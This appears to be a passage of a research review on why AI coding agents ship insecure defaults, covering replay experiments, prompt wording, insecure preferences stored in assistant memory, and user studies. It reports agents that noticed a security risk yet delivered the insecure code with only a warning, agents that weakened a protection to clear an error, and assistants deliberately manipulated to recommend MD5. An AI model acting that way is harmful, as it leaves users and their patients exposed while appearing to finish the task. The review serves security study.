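An audit of finished apps can show that a protection is missing, but not why the agent left it out. The agent may not have known about the protection, may have copied code that lacked it, or may have done exactly what the operator asked. A controlled experiment can help separate these causes because it repeats the same task with one thing changed. Ong and Vikati varied the framework, comparing FastAPI with Next.js. Other researchers have varied the wording of the request, the model, the harness and the project's existing code.

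### Seventy flaws, replayed

After auditing 200 apps, Deng and colleagues tested whether an agent would reintroduce the vulnerabilities they had found. They randomly sampled 70 vulnerabilities from seven of their eight failure modes, leaving out invented functions because those are hard to reproduce. For each vulnerability, they restored the project to its state just before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again, without mentioning the security problem. They then checked the result by hand for the same flaw or a similar one.

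The baseline used a short request in a non-expert's words, an unmodified harness and GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models. Seven other configurations each changed only the request, the harness or the model. Each configuration had three runs per flaw, for a total of 1,680 runs.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
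| Request adds "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Harness includes security-hardening instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

At baseline, the agent avoided the flaw in nearly three quarters of the runs, although all 70 flaws had occurred in real apps. The original apps came from Claude Code and Lovable, so the replays mostly measure how often a different model repeats those agents' known mistakes. The results don't give a flaw rate for new apps.

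The smaller differences in the table mean little, because chance plays a large part in any single run. In 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and configuration, three identical runs didn't all have the same outcome. Asking for a review prevented four returns in 210 runs, and the strongest model had one more return than the middle model.

The phrase "ready for production" has a much larger effect, though it contains no advice about passwords or permissions. For flaws that broke an unstated security rule, it reduced the number of runs in which the flaw returned from 16 of 66 to four. Liao and Xing's Android guidelines eliminated risky code by telling the models almost exactly what to write. With "ready for production", the agent had to supply the protections itself, so it must already have known about many of them.

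The phrase does indicate that real people will use the app, which is a good reason to add a permission check. But it doesn't help with a setting such as the 90-day access log, because a careful developer preparing an app for production could keep the log for a month or a year.

The hardened harness did about as well overall as the production wording. Forgotten "to do" tasks came back in six of 21 runs with the harness, the same as at baseline, and in three with the production wording, but a difference of three runs is too small to support a conclusion. A harness can apply its instructions in every session, so it doesn't depend on an operator remembering the phrase.

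### When a detailed request makes things worse

The detailed request increased returns in all seven failure modes. Deng and colleagues concluded from the records of the runs that technical instructions made the agent follow the request more literally and left it less room to use its own judgement about security.

Suppose the operator of the medication app writes, "Let people see their medicines." The agent has to work out whose medicines each person should see, and may therefore add a permission check. A more technical operator might instead ask for a page that returns all rows of the `entries` table, newest first. If the agent does exactly that, every patient can see everyone else's medicines.

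The explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the records, not from a further test. One such test would add to the detailed request a sentence saying that the instructions are incomplete.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, seem to have found the opposite. They wrote 165 small Python tasks at four levels of quality, from an expert's precise description to a novice's vague one, and gave them to ten models. Access-control flaws appeared in 13.6% of working solutions at the most precise level and 49.8% at the vaguest.

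The two results are compatible because the requests specify different things. Wang and colleagues described what a function should do and avoided saying how. For instance, a request could ask for text in a visually bold style without naming the HTML tag. Describing the result precisely seems to help, but prescribing a technique can do harm if the technique is unsafe or incomplete.

More precise prompts helped with some problems but not with injection-type flaws, which occurred at a rate of 31.3% at the most precise level and 30.8% at the vaguest. Pasting the user's text straight into a command is the shortest way to satisfy even a precise request.

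The vaguest requests also contained contradictions, so vagueness may not be the only cause of the rise. The models are from 2025 or earlier. The figures for agreement between raters are marked as placeholders for the final version, so it is unclear how consistently the raters sorted requests into the four levels.

In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) removed one phrase at a time from 150 requests and gave the shortened versions to three open models. Most removals made little difference. In Python, a scanner flagged more programs when the missing phrase began with a word such as "how" or came late in the request. The researchers infer that these phrases often contain conditions that keep the code safe.

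However, they compared each group of shortened requests with the other shortened requests, not with the full versions of the same requests. Only a long request has a sixth sentence to cut, and long requests may describe riskier programs. The percentages for "how" phrases are also consistent with a group of only 27 requests per model. Losing a condition like "only if the user is logged in" may well matter, but this experiment can't show how much.

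### Agents that recognised the risk

Flaws returned in 434 of the 1,680 replays. In 90 of those 434 (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk in the record of its work but still delivered the insecure code. It often added a warning, comment or recommendation instead of a fix.

Ignorance can't explain these 90 cases, and it may not explain all of the other 344, since an agent can know about a risk without writing it down. Deng and colleagues looked for signs that an agent knew about the risk only in runs where the flaw came back, so the 20.7% leaves out agents that noticed the problem and fixed it. It therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore risks they notice.

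An agent that warns about a risk instead of fixing it has still disclosed the risk if the warning reaches the user in a usable form, in the closing message and not just in a code comment. Deng and colleagues don't divide the 90 cases this way, so it's unknown how many users would have seen a usable warning. They recommend that an agent not be allowed to finish while a risk is unresolved. That makes sense for a login page that accepts any password, because the page remains insecure even if the agent warns the user.

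Other experiments also find that models can recognize security flaws that they fail to avoid when writing code. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave 89 vulnerable programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. All 89 programs were vulnerable, though, so a model that labeled every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

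*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, compared models' scores on secure-coding knowledge with how often they produced code that both worked and was secure. The knowledge score was higher in all 18 comparisons. Some gap is to be expected, because code that doesn't work fails the second measure even if it is secure.

### Why a security reminder helped so little in one test

*Broken by Default* is the main evidence that asking models for secure code barely helps. Blain and Noiseux gave 50 requests to five models, once normally and once with instructions to follow security best practices, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% (162 programs) to 60.8% (152). They conclude that developers shouldn't treat such instructions as meaningful protection.

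Two other experiments found larger effects. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex each build web apps from 100 specifications, once with an added paragraph of security requirements and once without, for a total of 400 apps. Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GoodVibe*, put "write code in a secure manner" before coding requests to six small open models.

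| Experiment | Measure | Without security wording | With security wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blain and Noiseux | Vulnerable programs | 64.8% | 60.8% |
| Andročec | Scanner findings per app | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| Thang and colleagues, C++ | Programs a judge model called unsafe | 64.9% | 48.4% |
| Thang and colleagues, Java | Programs a judge model called unsafe | 40.7% | 25.0% |

The age of the models explains part of the disagreement. Blain and Noiseux tested the wording on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large, all much older than the agents in the replay experiment. According to Andročec, a general security reminder in BaxBench helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not others. Most of Blain and Noiseux's five models aren't reasoning models. Age can't explain all of the disagreement, because the models that Thang and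 colleagues tested are also old, and small.

The tasks probably matter more. Two of the five categories in *Broken by Default* concern memory allocation and integer arithmetic, mostly in C, and the wording made almost no difference to memory allocation. Authentication and cryptography improved modestly. A typical memory flaw fits on one line:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves space for `n` four-byte integers. If `n` is 1,073,741,825, the program needs 4,294,967,300 bytes. That is too large for a 32-bit number, so the result wraps around to 4, and the program reserves four bytes and then writes far past them. Checking `n` before this line fixes the bug.

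Blain and Noiseux used their company's detector, which proves that a harmful value of `n` exists under 32-bit arithmetic. It doesn't show that an attacker could supply that value, and on a typical 64-bit computer the product wouldn't wrap around. The detector flagged 80 of 87 C programs. Cicalese and colleagues used the scanner CodeQL, which flagged under 1% of the C programs in their study. CodeQL also missed every C flaw that Blain and Noiseux had proved, so two researchers using different tools could reach opposite conclusions about the same code.

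Most of the improvement Andročec measured came from fixing problems with settings, such as missing security headers, loosely configured cookies and error messages that reveal too much. An agent can fix these once for a whole app, and they are much more like the defaults in the medication app than an overflow check is. He notes that hints about the vulnerability didn't help agents in SusVibes, where they had to change existing projects. A security paragraph seems to work best when an agent is starting a new project and still has to choose the defaults.

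These results come from automated scanners, some of which sent test attacks to the running apps. Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit the reported problems. The security paragraph was longer and more specific than a reminder, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of giving the agent more instructions.

### What the security paragraph added

The paragraph in the Andročec experiment told the agents to hash passwords, secure session cookies and restrict users to their own data. Twenty of the Node.js specifications described apps with no users or accounts. Of the 38 apps he could compare, 36 declared a login or session package when the request included the paragraph, and 17 did when it didn't. The agents apparently treated a rule about passwords as a request for a login system.

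The average number of packages that an app directly relied on rose from about three to more than six. Serious problems in the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54, but serious published warnings about their packages rose from 198 to 344. Much of the increase came from packages that also install a long chain of build tools.

The paragraph required "bcrypt or Argon2" for passwords but didn't name a package. Some agents picked `bcrypt`, which brings in the build tools, and others picked `bcryptjs`, which does the same job without them. Among the apps that needed this or a similar choice, the 12 that used only the simpler packages had no serious warnings, while the other 67 had about five each. The agents weren't assigned their packages at random and 11 of the 12 apps came from Claude Code, so this isn't a controlled result. But it illustrates how a request for one safe default can create another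 default that the operator never sees.

### Code nearby and preferences from last month

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy flaws from the project they work in. They removed a passage from a real C or C++ project at a place where programmers had once made a memory error, and asked an agent to write the missing code. The agent got the same request in two versions of the project, but similar code elsewhere contained the necessary check in only one of them.

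Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the version with insecure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. The comparison used only 20 pairs of versions. Sun and colleagues also chose places with similar code to copy, so the effect on ordinary tasks is probably smaller. When agents built a new back end next to unrelated insecure ones, the share of programs that were both correct and secure was only 3.4 percentage points lower than when there were no other back ends.

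Telling the agents to follow the project's style strengthened the effect of neighbouring code, good or bad. Warning them not to copy bugs weakened the effect but didn't remove it. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead to explain their choice, they pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases. Explanations after the fact can be wrong, but the experiment supports these because changing the neighbouring code changed the result.

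An assistant may also carry a user's preferences from one project to the next. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, told assistants to remember an insecure habit "for ease of debugging", such as using an outdated hash function. They then opened a new session and asked for code in which the habit would matter. Across four assistants and five programming languages, the stored preference raised the rate of vulnerable code by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points.

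For Python, they compared a stored preference with the same preference written in the request:

| Where the preference was | ChatGPT: vulnerable | ChatGPT: vulnerable code with a warning | Gemini: vulnerable | Gemini: vulnerable code with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 53.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% | 13.9% |
| In memory | 64.0% | 27.6% | 70.3% | 15.2% |
| In the request | 61.3% | 67.4% | 62.0% | 57.5% |

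When the preference was in the request, ChatGPT and Gemini warned users far more often and mentioned the preference in more than half of their answers. When it came from memory, ChatGPT mentioned it in 2.3% of answers and Gemini in 10.3%. The assistants therefore rarely mention the preferences that users are most likely to have forgotten. For example, an operator who once asked for full request logs while debugging could later get medicine names in the logs of a different app because the assistant remembered that preference.

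The habits in this experiment were deliberately chosen to match the tasks, and the ChatGPT and Gemini results come from mid-2025 tests of now-outdated models. Among the tasks where memory had caused the flaw, adding a sentence about security roughly halved the vulnerable code, but for ChatGPT it also reduced the share of programs that worked from 77.8% to 61.9%. Screening preferences before the assistant stored them caught every insecure one and avoided this drop.

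### Training a model to write safer code

When users don't mention security in their requests, a developer can try to change what the model does by default. Thang and colleagues had each model judge whether code samples were secure, identified the parts of its network that most influenced its answers, and retrained only those parts on secure examples.

After training, the average share of C++ programs that the judge model classified as safe rose from 35.1% to 87.5%. For Java it rose from 59.3% to 76.0%, barely above the 75.0% that the untrained models reached with the one-line reminder, but training works without the reminder. However, the judge was a very small model trained for this purpose, and it could mistake code that looks careful for code that is safe.

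One of their examples shows a side effect of the retraining. The request asked for a C++ program with a text "that will cause a buffer overflow". The original model wrote one, while the retrained model added size checks that prevented the overflow. Those checks are a sensible default for an app, but a teacher who wanted to demonstrate the flaw would have received the wrong program.

### Four explanations compared

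Lack of knowledge does not explain the missing standard protections well. Agents often recognise the flaw when asked to review their code, and adding "ready for production" to the prompt more than halved the returns, though the phrase contains no information about security. The weaker GPT-5.6 model did make more mistakes, so knowledge or skill still matters somewhat. Agents can also lack knowledge of the project, as in the medical records system, where the permission rule appeared only in another file. They may also not know whether the app is for one person's laptop or for hundreds of patients.

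Literal obedience to the prompt could explain the results of the detailed requests, the login systems in apps without users, and the remembered debugging habits, but not the flaws that appear after a short request with no mention of privacy or security.

For those, a better explanation is that the agent prioritises visible function. It gets the feature working and stops, because nothing in the task requires more. In the baseline replays, the flaws that returned most often (13 of 27 runs) were those an agent had originally introduced by weakening a protection to clear an error. The 90 runs with a recognised risk also fit this explanation, since the agent treated the protection as something that could wait.

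The explanation with the strongest experimental support is that models imitate code in the same project, because Sun and colleagues changed that code and little else. The evidence that models repeat common code from their training data is less direct. Blain and Noiseux argue that models omit overflow checks because most C code on the internet omits them too, but they didn't measure how common the checks are in the training data or vary that data.

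Imitation of training data could even explain the production result. Published demos tend to skip protections, and code that programmers describe as ready for production tends to include them, so the phrase may simply prompt the model to imitate better code. A request for "a quick demo that 500 patients will start using tomorrow" would help test this. An agent that responds to the word "demo" by imitating published demos would leave the protections out, while one that had only lacked a reason to add them would include them to protect the patients.

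## What users notice, accept and believe

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly examined the code as the agent delivered it. In practice, the person publishing the app might first read the code, question a setting or ask for a second look. An agent's bad defaults would do much less harm if people usually caught them.

### Two experiments from 2022

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 47 people, most of them students, attempted short security-related programming tasks. Of these, 33 could question Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI, and copy its answers. The other 14 had no assistant. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. Two raters judged each solution.

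| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in C | 21% | 14% |

The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". Each person in the smaller group accounts for seven percentage points. With all five tasks pooled and experience taken into account, the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, when the usual threshold is 0.05). The paper also contradicts itself on the database task. The text says that 7% of the unassisted group left an injection flaw, compared with 36% of the assisted group, but the results table puts the unassisted figure at 21%. Still, the assisted group did worse on four of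 the five tasks.

The signing task shows how users can miss an insecure default. The most common mistake among participants who used the assistant was a weak source of random numbers, which came with the library the assistant had picked. The documentation of some such libraries warns that they are insecure. One participant received code with a missing import, worked out from the error message which library it needed, wrote tests, and submitted the answer when the tests passed. The participant could see the library's name, but neither the error nor the tests gave any reason to consider a different one.

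Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) reported a more reassuring result in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping list program in C. Half received suggestions from a Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers then read the submissions together and marked the security bugs.

Sandoval and colleagues used a test borrowed from medicine to check whether students with an AI assistant produced severe bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. The 10% is the tolerable margin they chose, though people often cite it as the study's finding. The assisted students averaged fewer bugs per line, with up to 22% fewer severe ones. The 10% test succeeded for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly failed for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). But the assisted group had slightly more severe bugs per function, 2.21 against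 2.09.

The two experiments differ in so many ways that their results don't really conflict. Perry and colleagues counted secure answers, while Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line. Codex gave participants in the first experiment whole answers on request and those in the second a few lines at a time. The programming language may matter too, since the one C task in the first experiment also showed no clear harm.

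The most relevant difference for defaults is probably how much the participants had to decide. The shopping list task came with a file that fixed the name, inputs and outputs of every function, and no student had to choose a cipher or a signing library. Participants in the other experiment faced those choices, and the assistant often made them.

The students still picked up bugs from the assistant. Sandoval and colleagues traced one in which the program stores the memory address of a product's name instead of copying the name. Of the 24 assisted students whose final code contained this bug, 17 had first encountered it in a suggestion. But 63% of the assisted students' bugs were in code they had typed themselves, and they had typed a similar share of their code (60%).

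### Professionals with newer assistants

Codex is long obsolete, and later experiments have mostly recruited working programmers. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 159 of them, mostly freelancers, to build a small web app where users register, log in and manage a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. The researchers instructed everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working apps for five kinds of flaw.

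| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Database injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Runs scripts that users type in | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Accepts requests forged by other sites | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checks on input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Apps built without AI avoided an average of 1.81 of the five flaws, compared with 2.07 for those built with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The individual rows suggest that Gemini helped with password storage and perhaps injection, but did little to prevent the other flaws.

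The problem in the fourth row would be serious in the medication app. If a logged-in patient opens a malicious page in another tab, that page can make the browser send the app a "delete this entry" request with the patient's login attached. More than nine in ten apps in every group lacked a defence against this, although the programmers knew that security mattered.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 professional Java programmers, who each did one task with GitHub Copilot and another without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a Gmail user's permission to count unread messages. With Copilot, 20 of 22 Gmail programs worked, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Copilot made no significant difference to security. No solution in either condition was fully secure,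 though a single missing security measure was enough to disqualify a solution.

The Gmail task also produced a privacy default that nobody had requested. After the user consents, Google issues a token that gives the program access to the mailbox. Participants were instructed to obtain the token but were not asked to store it. Some programs stored it, always in an unencrypted local file, so anyone who can copy the file can use the token. The paper's two code samples, one written with Copilot and one without, both save the token to a folder named "tokens". The programmer and Copilot may well have drawn on the same published example.

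### How much people check

The 15 engineers in the study by Bappy and colleagues left security out of their first prompts. Fourteen of them then did a coding task with Gemini, and two of those caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned.

One of the two was building a way for users to update their profiles. In simplified form, the assistant had written:

```python
user_id = request.json["user_id"]   # whatever the sender typed
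update_profile(user_id, request.json)
```

The code followed the task, which specified a request containing a `user_id`, but it also let any user edit anyone's profile by sending a different `user_id`. In the medication app, one patient could overwrite another's list this way, and the app would look fine in normal use. One engineer saw the problem immediately. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained and learned about a risk of overload attacks that he hadn't considered.

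The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. They had just been interviewed about security, which should have made them more careful than usual, but the code was never going to be used. One engineer said he was satisfied with the result for a study but wouldn't have been at work.

People who say it's important to check an AI assistant's answers often use its code without checking all of it. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, recorded the screens of 21 computer science students as they programmed. Eleven of the students said in interviews that it was important to check an assistant's answers, but only two checked every piece of code before using it. Fourteen said they didn't trust assistants on security, but at least two of them pasted in an assistant's security code anyway.

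Other measures of how users review suggestions are less direct. In the study by Jost and colleagues, participants who used Gemini estimated that they had adopted about 57% of its suggestions, but that figure doesn't separate suggestions they read carefully from ones they didn't. Perry and colleagues compared the final answers with Codex's output and found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits. Editing may have made the code safer, or people who knew about security may have edited more.

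### Confidence

On every task in the 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, participants with the AI assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it. Even among participants whose answers to the encryption task were insecure, the average rating was 3.5 for those who had used the assistant and 2.0 for those who hadn't.

The professionals in the Copilot experiment were overconfident with or without AI. After the connection task, one of the 22 people who had used Copilot said their solution was insecure, as did three of the 22 who hadn't. After the Gmail task, the numbers were two and five. Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these answers. They counted people as having noticed a problem only if they disagreed that their solution was secure, so anyone who chose the neutral option counted as not having noticed.

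Glas, Nirschl and colleagues argue in *Insecure by design?*, a briefing paper from the University of Regensburg and partners, that for less experienced developers, working code becomes "good enough". The paper gives recommendations and reports no experiment of its own. Its example is a file upload function from ChatGPT that works but lets a visitor overwrite other files. A participant in the Gemini experiment described the underlying difficulty, saying they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations to know" whether the code was insecure.

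Warnings don't always stop developers from accepting insecure suggestions. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelancers a password storage task. Most worked with an assistant manipulated to recommend MD5, an outdated hash function that is far too fast for passwords. Security prompts, warnings and official guidelines all raised awareness, but 32% of the participants who had been notified about the insecure advice still accepted a weak suggestion, believing it was secure. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, 2023) also reported that tools manipulated to give insecure suggestions strongly influenced the security of the code developers wrote.

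An assistant that gives deliberately bad advice is unusual, but the 32% is still relevant to ordinary disclosure. Users can receive a notice, and even read it, and still misunderstand what the program does.

### Passwords before and after assistants

Password storage is the one default for which researchers have studied programmers both before and after assistants became common. In an experiment before ChatGPT's release, Naiakshina and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to write the registration page of a social network. Half were told to store passwords securely, and everyone in the other half stored them in plain text. Yardim and colleagues, who describe this work, write that a later study with freelancers also found significantly fewer secure solutions when the instructions didn't mention security.

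They repeated both experiments in 2023 and 2024 and allowed participants to use AI. Some participants were told to store passwords securely, some were told to use an AI tool, some were told to do both, and some were told neither.

The student results are hard to interpret because only eight of the 21 students got their program to store anything. Seven of those eight hashed the password. Two of the seven had received no security instruction, and in the original experiment nobody without that instruction hashed the password. However, one of the two copied the code from a blog post, not from an assistant. Nobody in the group without any instructions had a working program, so their results don't show what they would have stored.

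In the experiment with 80 freelancers, security instructions significantly improved password storage, and telling people to use AI as well didn't weaken the effect. By the end, 69 of the 80 had hashed the passwords, including some who first stored them in plain text and were asked to fix it. Eight only encoded them in Base64.

Claude Code and Codex have since improved on this result, salting and hashing passwords without being asked in all of Ong and Vikati's sessions. Someone who forgets to mention passwords today will probably get better storage than the uninstructed students wrote by hand. This provides a small part of the human comparison missing from the audits of live apps. It favours the agents, but only for one very well-known protection.

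The students' recordings also show how users can lead an assistant to abandon a good default. ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to one student and supplied secure code. The student couldn't get the library to load, told ChatGPT that adding libraries wasn't possible, and asked how to hash a password without one. ChatGPT suggested SHA-256, a fast general-purpose hash function, without a salt, and the student used it. The goal had become getting past the obstacle, as it had for the agents that cleared an error by weakening a protection.

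### Keeping what is already there

People tend to keep a preselected option, even when changing it would be easy. Researchers call this the default effect and have studied it in settings such as pension enrolment and organ donation. Two common explanations are that changing an option takes effort and that people read the preselected one as a recommendation. Both could apply to the preselected open link in Grok's app builder.

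Effect sizes from research on forms can't be used to estimate how many users are content with a silent default. A person filling in a pension form can see the ticked box, so the experiment measures how often people leave it ticked. Someone who never opens the code isn't shown a choice, and will keep a 90-day log whether they would have preferred 30 days, a year or exactly 90.

Programmers also keep their tools' defaults. In the Copilot experiment's connection task, Java's standard tools checked by default that a trusted authority had vouched for the server's certificate, and 41 of the 44 programmers left this check in place. Programmers had to add a second check themselves to confirm that the certificate belonged to the intended server, and none of the 44 did. An attacker with a valid certificate for some other site could therefore pose as the server.

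With or without Copilot, most programs were protected where the library's default was safe and exposed where safety took an extra step. But the experiment made the safe default unusually easy to keep, because Mousavi and colleagues had installed their server's certificate on every machine in advance. In an ordinary project, the certificate check may fail with an error, and switching it off is a quick way to remove the error.

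The scan of popular Android apps fits the same pattern, since nearly all the apps with unrestricted backup had kept Android's default setting. Neither result shows whether the programmers had considered the alternative.

### Whether people knew there was a choice

If the finished code stores a password unsalted, the programmer may never have heard of salt, may have overlooked it, or may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Most of these experiments counted vulnerabilities, and the counts don't show which of these was the reason.

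In the recordings and interviews that Yardim and colleagues collected, one student asked ChatGPT about password validation and received an answer that also mentioned bcrypt. The student adopted all the other suggestions but left out bcrypt, and later said they hadn't been aware of security. Another student copied code from ChatGPT that used bcrypt with a salt and scored six points out of seven, but did not know in the interview what salting was.

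The second student's ignorance of the password setting did no harm, because the assistant had picked one that informed people agree on. Not knowing about a retention period would matter more. The operator of the medication app can't tell patients how long the app keeps their entries, or object on their behalf, without knowing that the setting exists.

Mousavi and colleagues describe a case in which disclosure didn't change what the user did. A participant with a working Gmail program asked Copilot to review it for security. Copilot recommended encrypted storage for credentials, among other things, but the participant read the advice and ended the task without acting on it. When the researchers later added one request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings and 42% of the missing server checks. It didn't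 address several of the missing protections in the Gmail programs.

A more direct experiment would have people build the medication app with an agent and then ask them how long it keeps entries, who can read them and what the log contains. The researchers could compare the answers with the code to find out which defaults were silent. They could then reveal the actual settings and ask participants which ones they would change, to learn whether those defaults mattered to anyone. The Aporia study, which presented design decisions to programmers, is closer to this experiment than the studies that count vulnerabilities.

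Such an experiment should also include people who can't program. Everyone in the studies above could program at least a little, and even the 2022 Codex experiment required participants to read a simple loop. Someone who runs a support group would be unlikely to spot the flaw in the profile code, but might have firmer views than a freelance programmer about whether the group's volunteers should be able to see who takes antidepressants.

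## Experiments with asking the user before coding

A person who can't read code can still say how long an app should keep its records if the agent asks. In most experiments on clarifying questions, researchers remove part of a programming task's complete description. The agent gets the shortened version and may question a simulated user, which is a script or another language model with access to the full description. The researchers then score the questions by how much of the missing information they recovered, and the program by whether it passes the tests for the original task.

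*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), for example, replaced "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key" with "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'". One agent asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Another sorted the list in ascending order without asking.

### Three responses to a gap

An agent that meets a gap in a request can ask about it, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of recognising it. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, used this classification for research agents, which search the web and write reports. In the medication app, the responses might look like this:

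| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ask | "Should entries disappear after a year, or stay until the patient deletes them?" |
| State an assumption and proceed | "You didn't give a retention period, so I'll keep entries until the patient deletes them." |
| No recognition | The agent builds the app and never mentions retention |

Wen and colleagues labelled about 192 of 1,922 responses by hand and had GPT-5.4 mini label the same ones. The two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement), so the model labelled the rest. The research agents got no hint that a request might be incomplete. With a hint, the test would partly have measured how well they follow an instruction to ask.

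The labels were based on both the agent's recorded reasoning and its answer, so an assumption could count as stated even if it was missing from the report to the user. A study of silent defaults would have to label the closing message separately, because many users never open the reasoning.

### ClarEval's scripted user

ClarEval contains 750 short programming problems in three versions each. One version lacks the goal, one lacks a necessary condition, and one has a vague word in place of a precise term. GPT-4o wrote the versions, and three senior engineers reviewed them.

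All 11 agents in the benchmark had instructions to ask about unclear requests and not to guess, so the results don't show how often agents ask unprompted. Results still varied widely. Over a whole conversation, GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing details and CodeLlama-70B recovered 38.5%. GPT5-Coder often put several questions in one message and needed about 1.5 turns to recover a detail. Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4 because it tended to ask one question and wait for the answer before generating the next.

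Questions about a specific detail worked best. General questions such as "Can you provide more details?" matched nothing in the simulated user's script, and every unmatched question received the reply "I don't have specific requirements for that; please follow standard best practices."

A question about how long to keep access logs would have received the same answer. A real operator might well give that answer too, but it leaves the decision to the agent, and there is no agreed best practice for log retention.

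Li, Wu and Chang measured the effect on success by giving GPT-4o the shortened tasks, then the same tasks with the missing information restored. It solved 8.94% of the shortened tasks and 89.02% of the restored ones. This improvement is the most that perfect questioning could achieve, since GPT-4o didn't have to ask for the information. The gap is also large by design, because some of the shortened tasks say little more than "process this list". The comparison probably didn't cover all 750 tasks, because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems in a set of 164, the size of one of ClarEval's two source collections.

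The paper's finer breakdown is less reliable. It gives identical figures for two different measures in all 33 combinations of agent and type of gap, so at least one set must be wrong.

### Which questions a user can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) had GPT-5 remove selected kinds of information, such as error messages or the expected behaviour, from reports of real problems in open-source Python projects. On 700 of the resulting tasks, an agent that couldn't ask questions solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

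Missing error messages were most closely associated with failure, followed by missing details about how to implement the repair. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative. According to the study, the information people most often leave out isn't the information that matters most. However, its text gives 65% as the share of incomplete reports that lack the expected behaviour, while its table gives that figure for error information. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most useful, which contradicts the study's claim.

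The researchers called a question answerable if the shortened report lacked the answer and the full report contained it. Answerable questions tended to request something the user could see or do:

| Easier to answer | Harder to answer |
|---|---|
| Share the error trace | In what order do the internal components run? |
| Which Python version do you use? | What is the optimal version? |
| Send a ten-line script that shows the problem | Describe your entire architecture |
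| Run this test and share the output | What would happen if you restructured the code? |

They then trained a small model to write questions. Its reward had four equal parts: not asking for information already in the report, not reusing stock questions, asking answerable questions, and asking about information that matters for success. GPT-5 answered the questions from the full report, and a separate agent received the answers and wrote the code.

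| Who wrote the questions | Average number of questions | Share of 250 tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Trained model | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

The trained model succeeded on only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that it reached 88% of the performance possible with the full report, but asking nothing reaches 54%. A more useful figure is that the questions recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information (14.4 of 19.2 percentage points).

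When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. Even with the full reward, only about 37% of the trained model's questions were answerable. The study doesn't report how often the model would ask unprompted either, because its only task was to write questions.

This definition of answerable would work badly for privacy choices. A bug report rarely mentions a retention period, so a question about one would count as unanswerable and lower the reward, even though the operator of the medication app could answer it in a few seconds.

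### Client projects from Upwork

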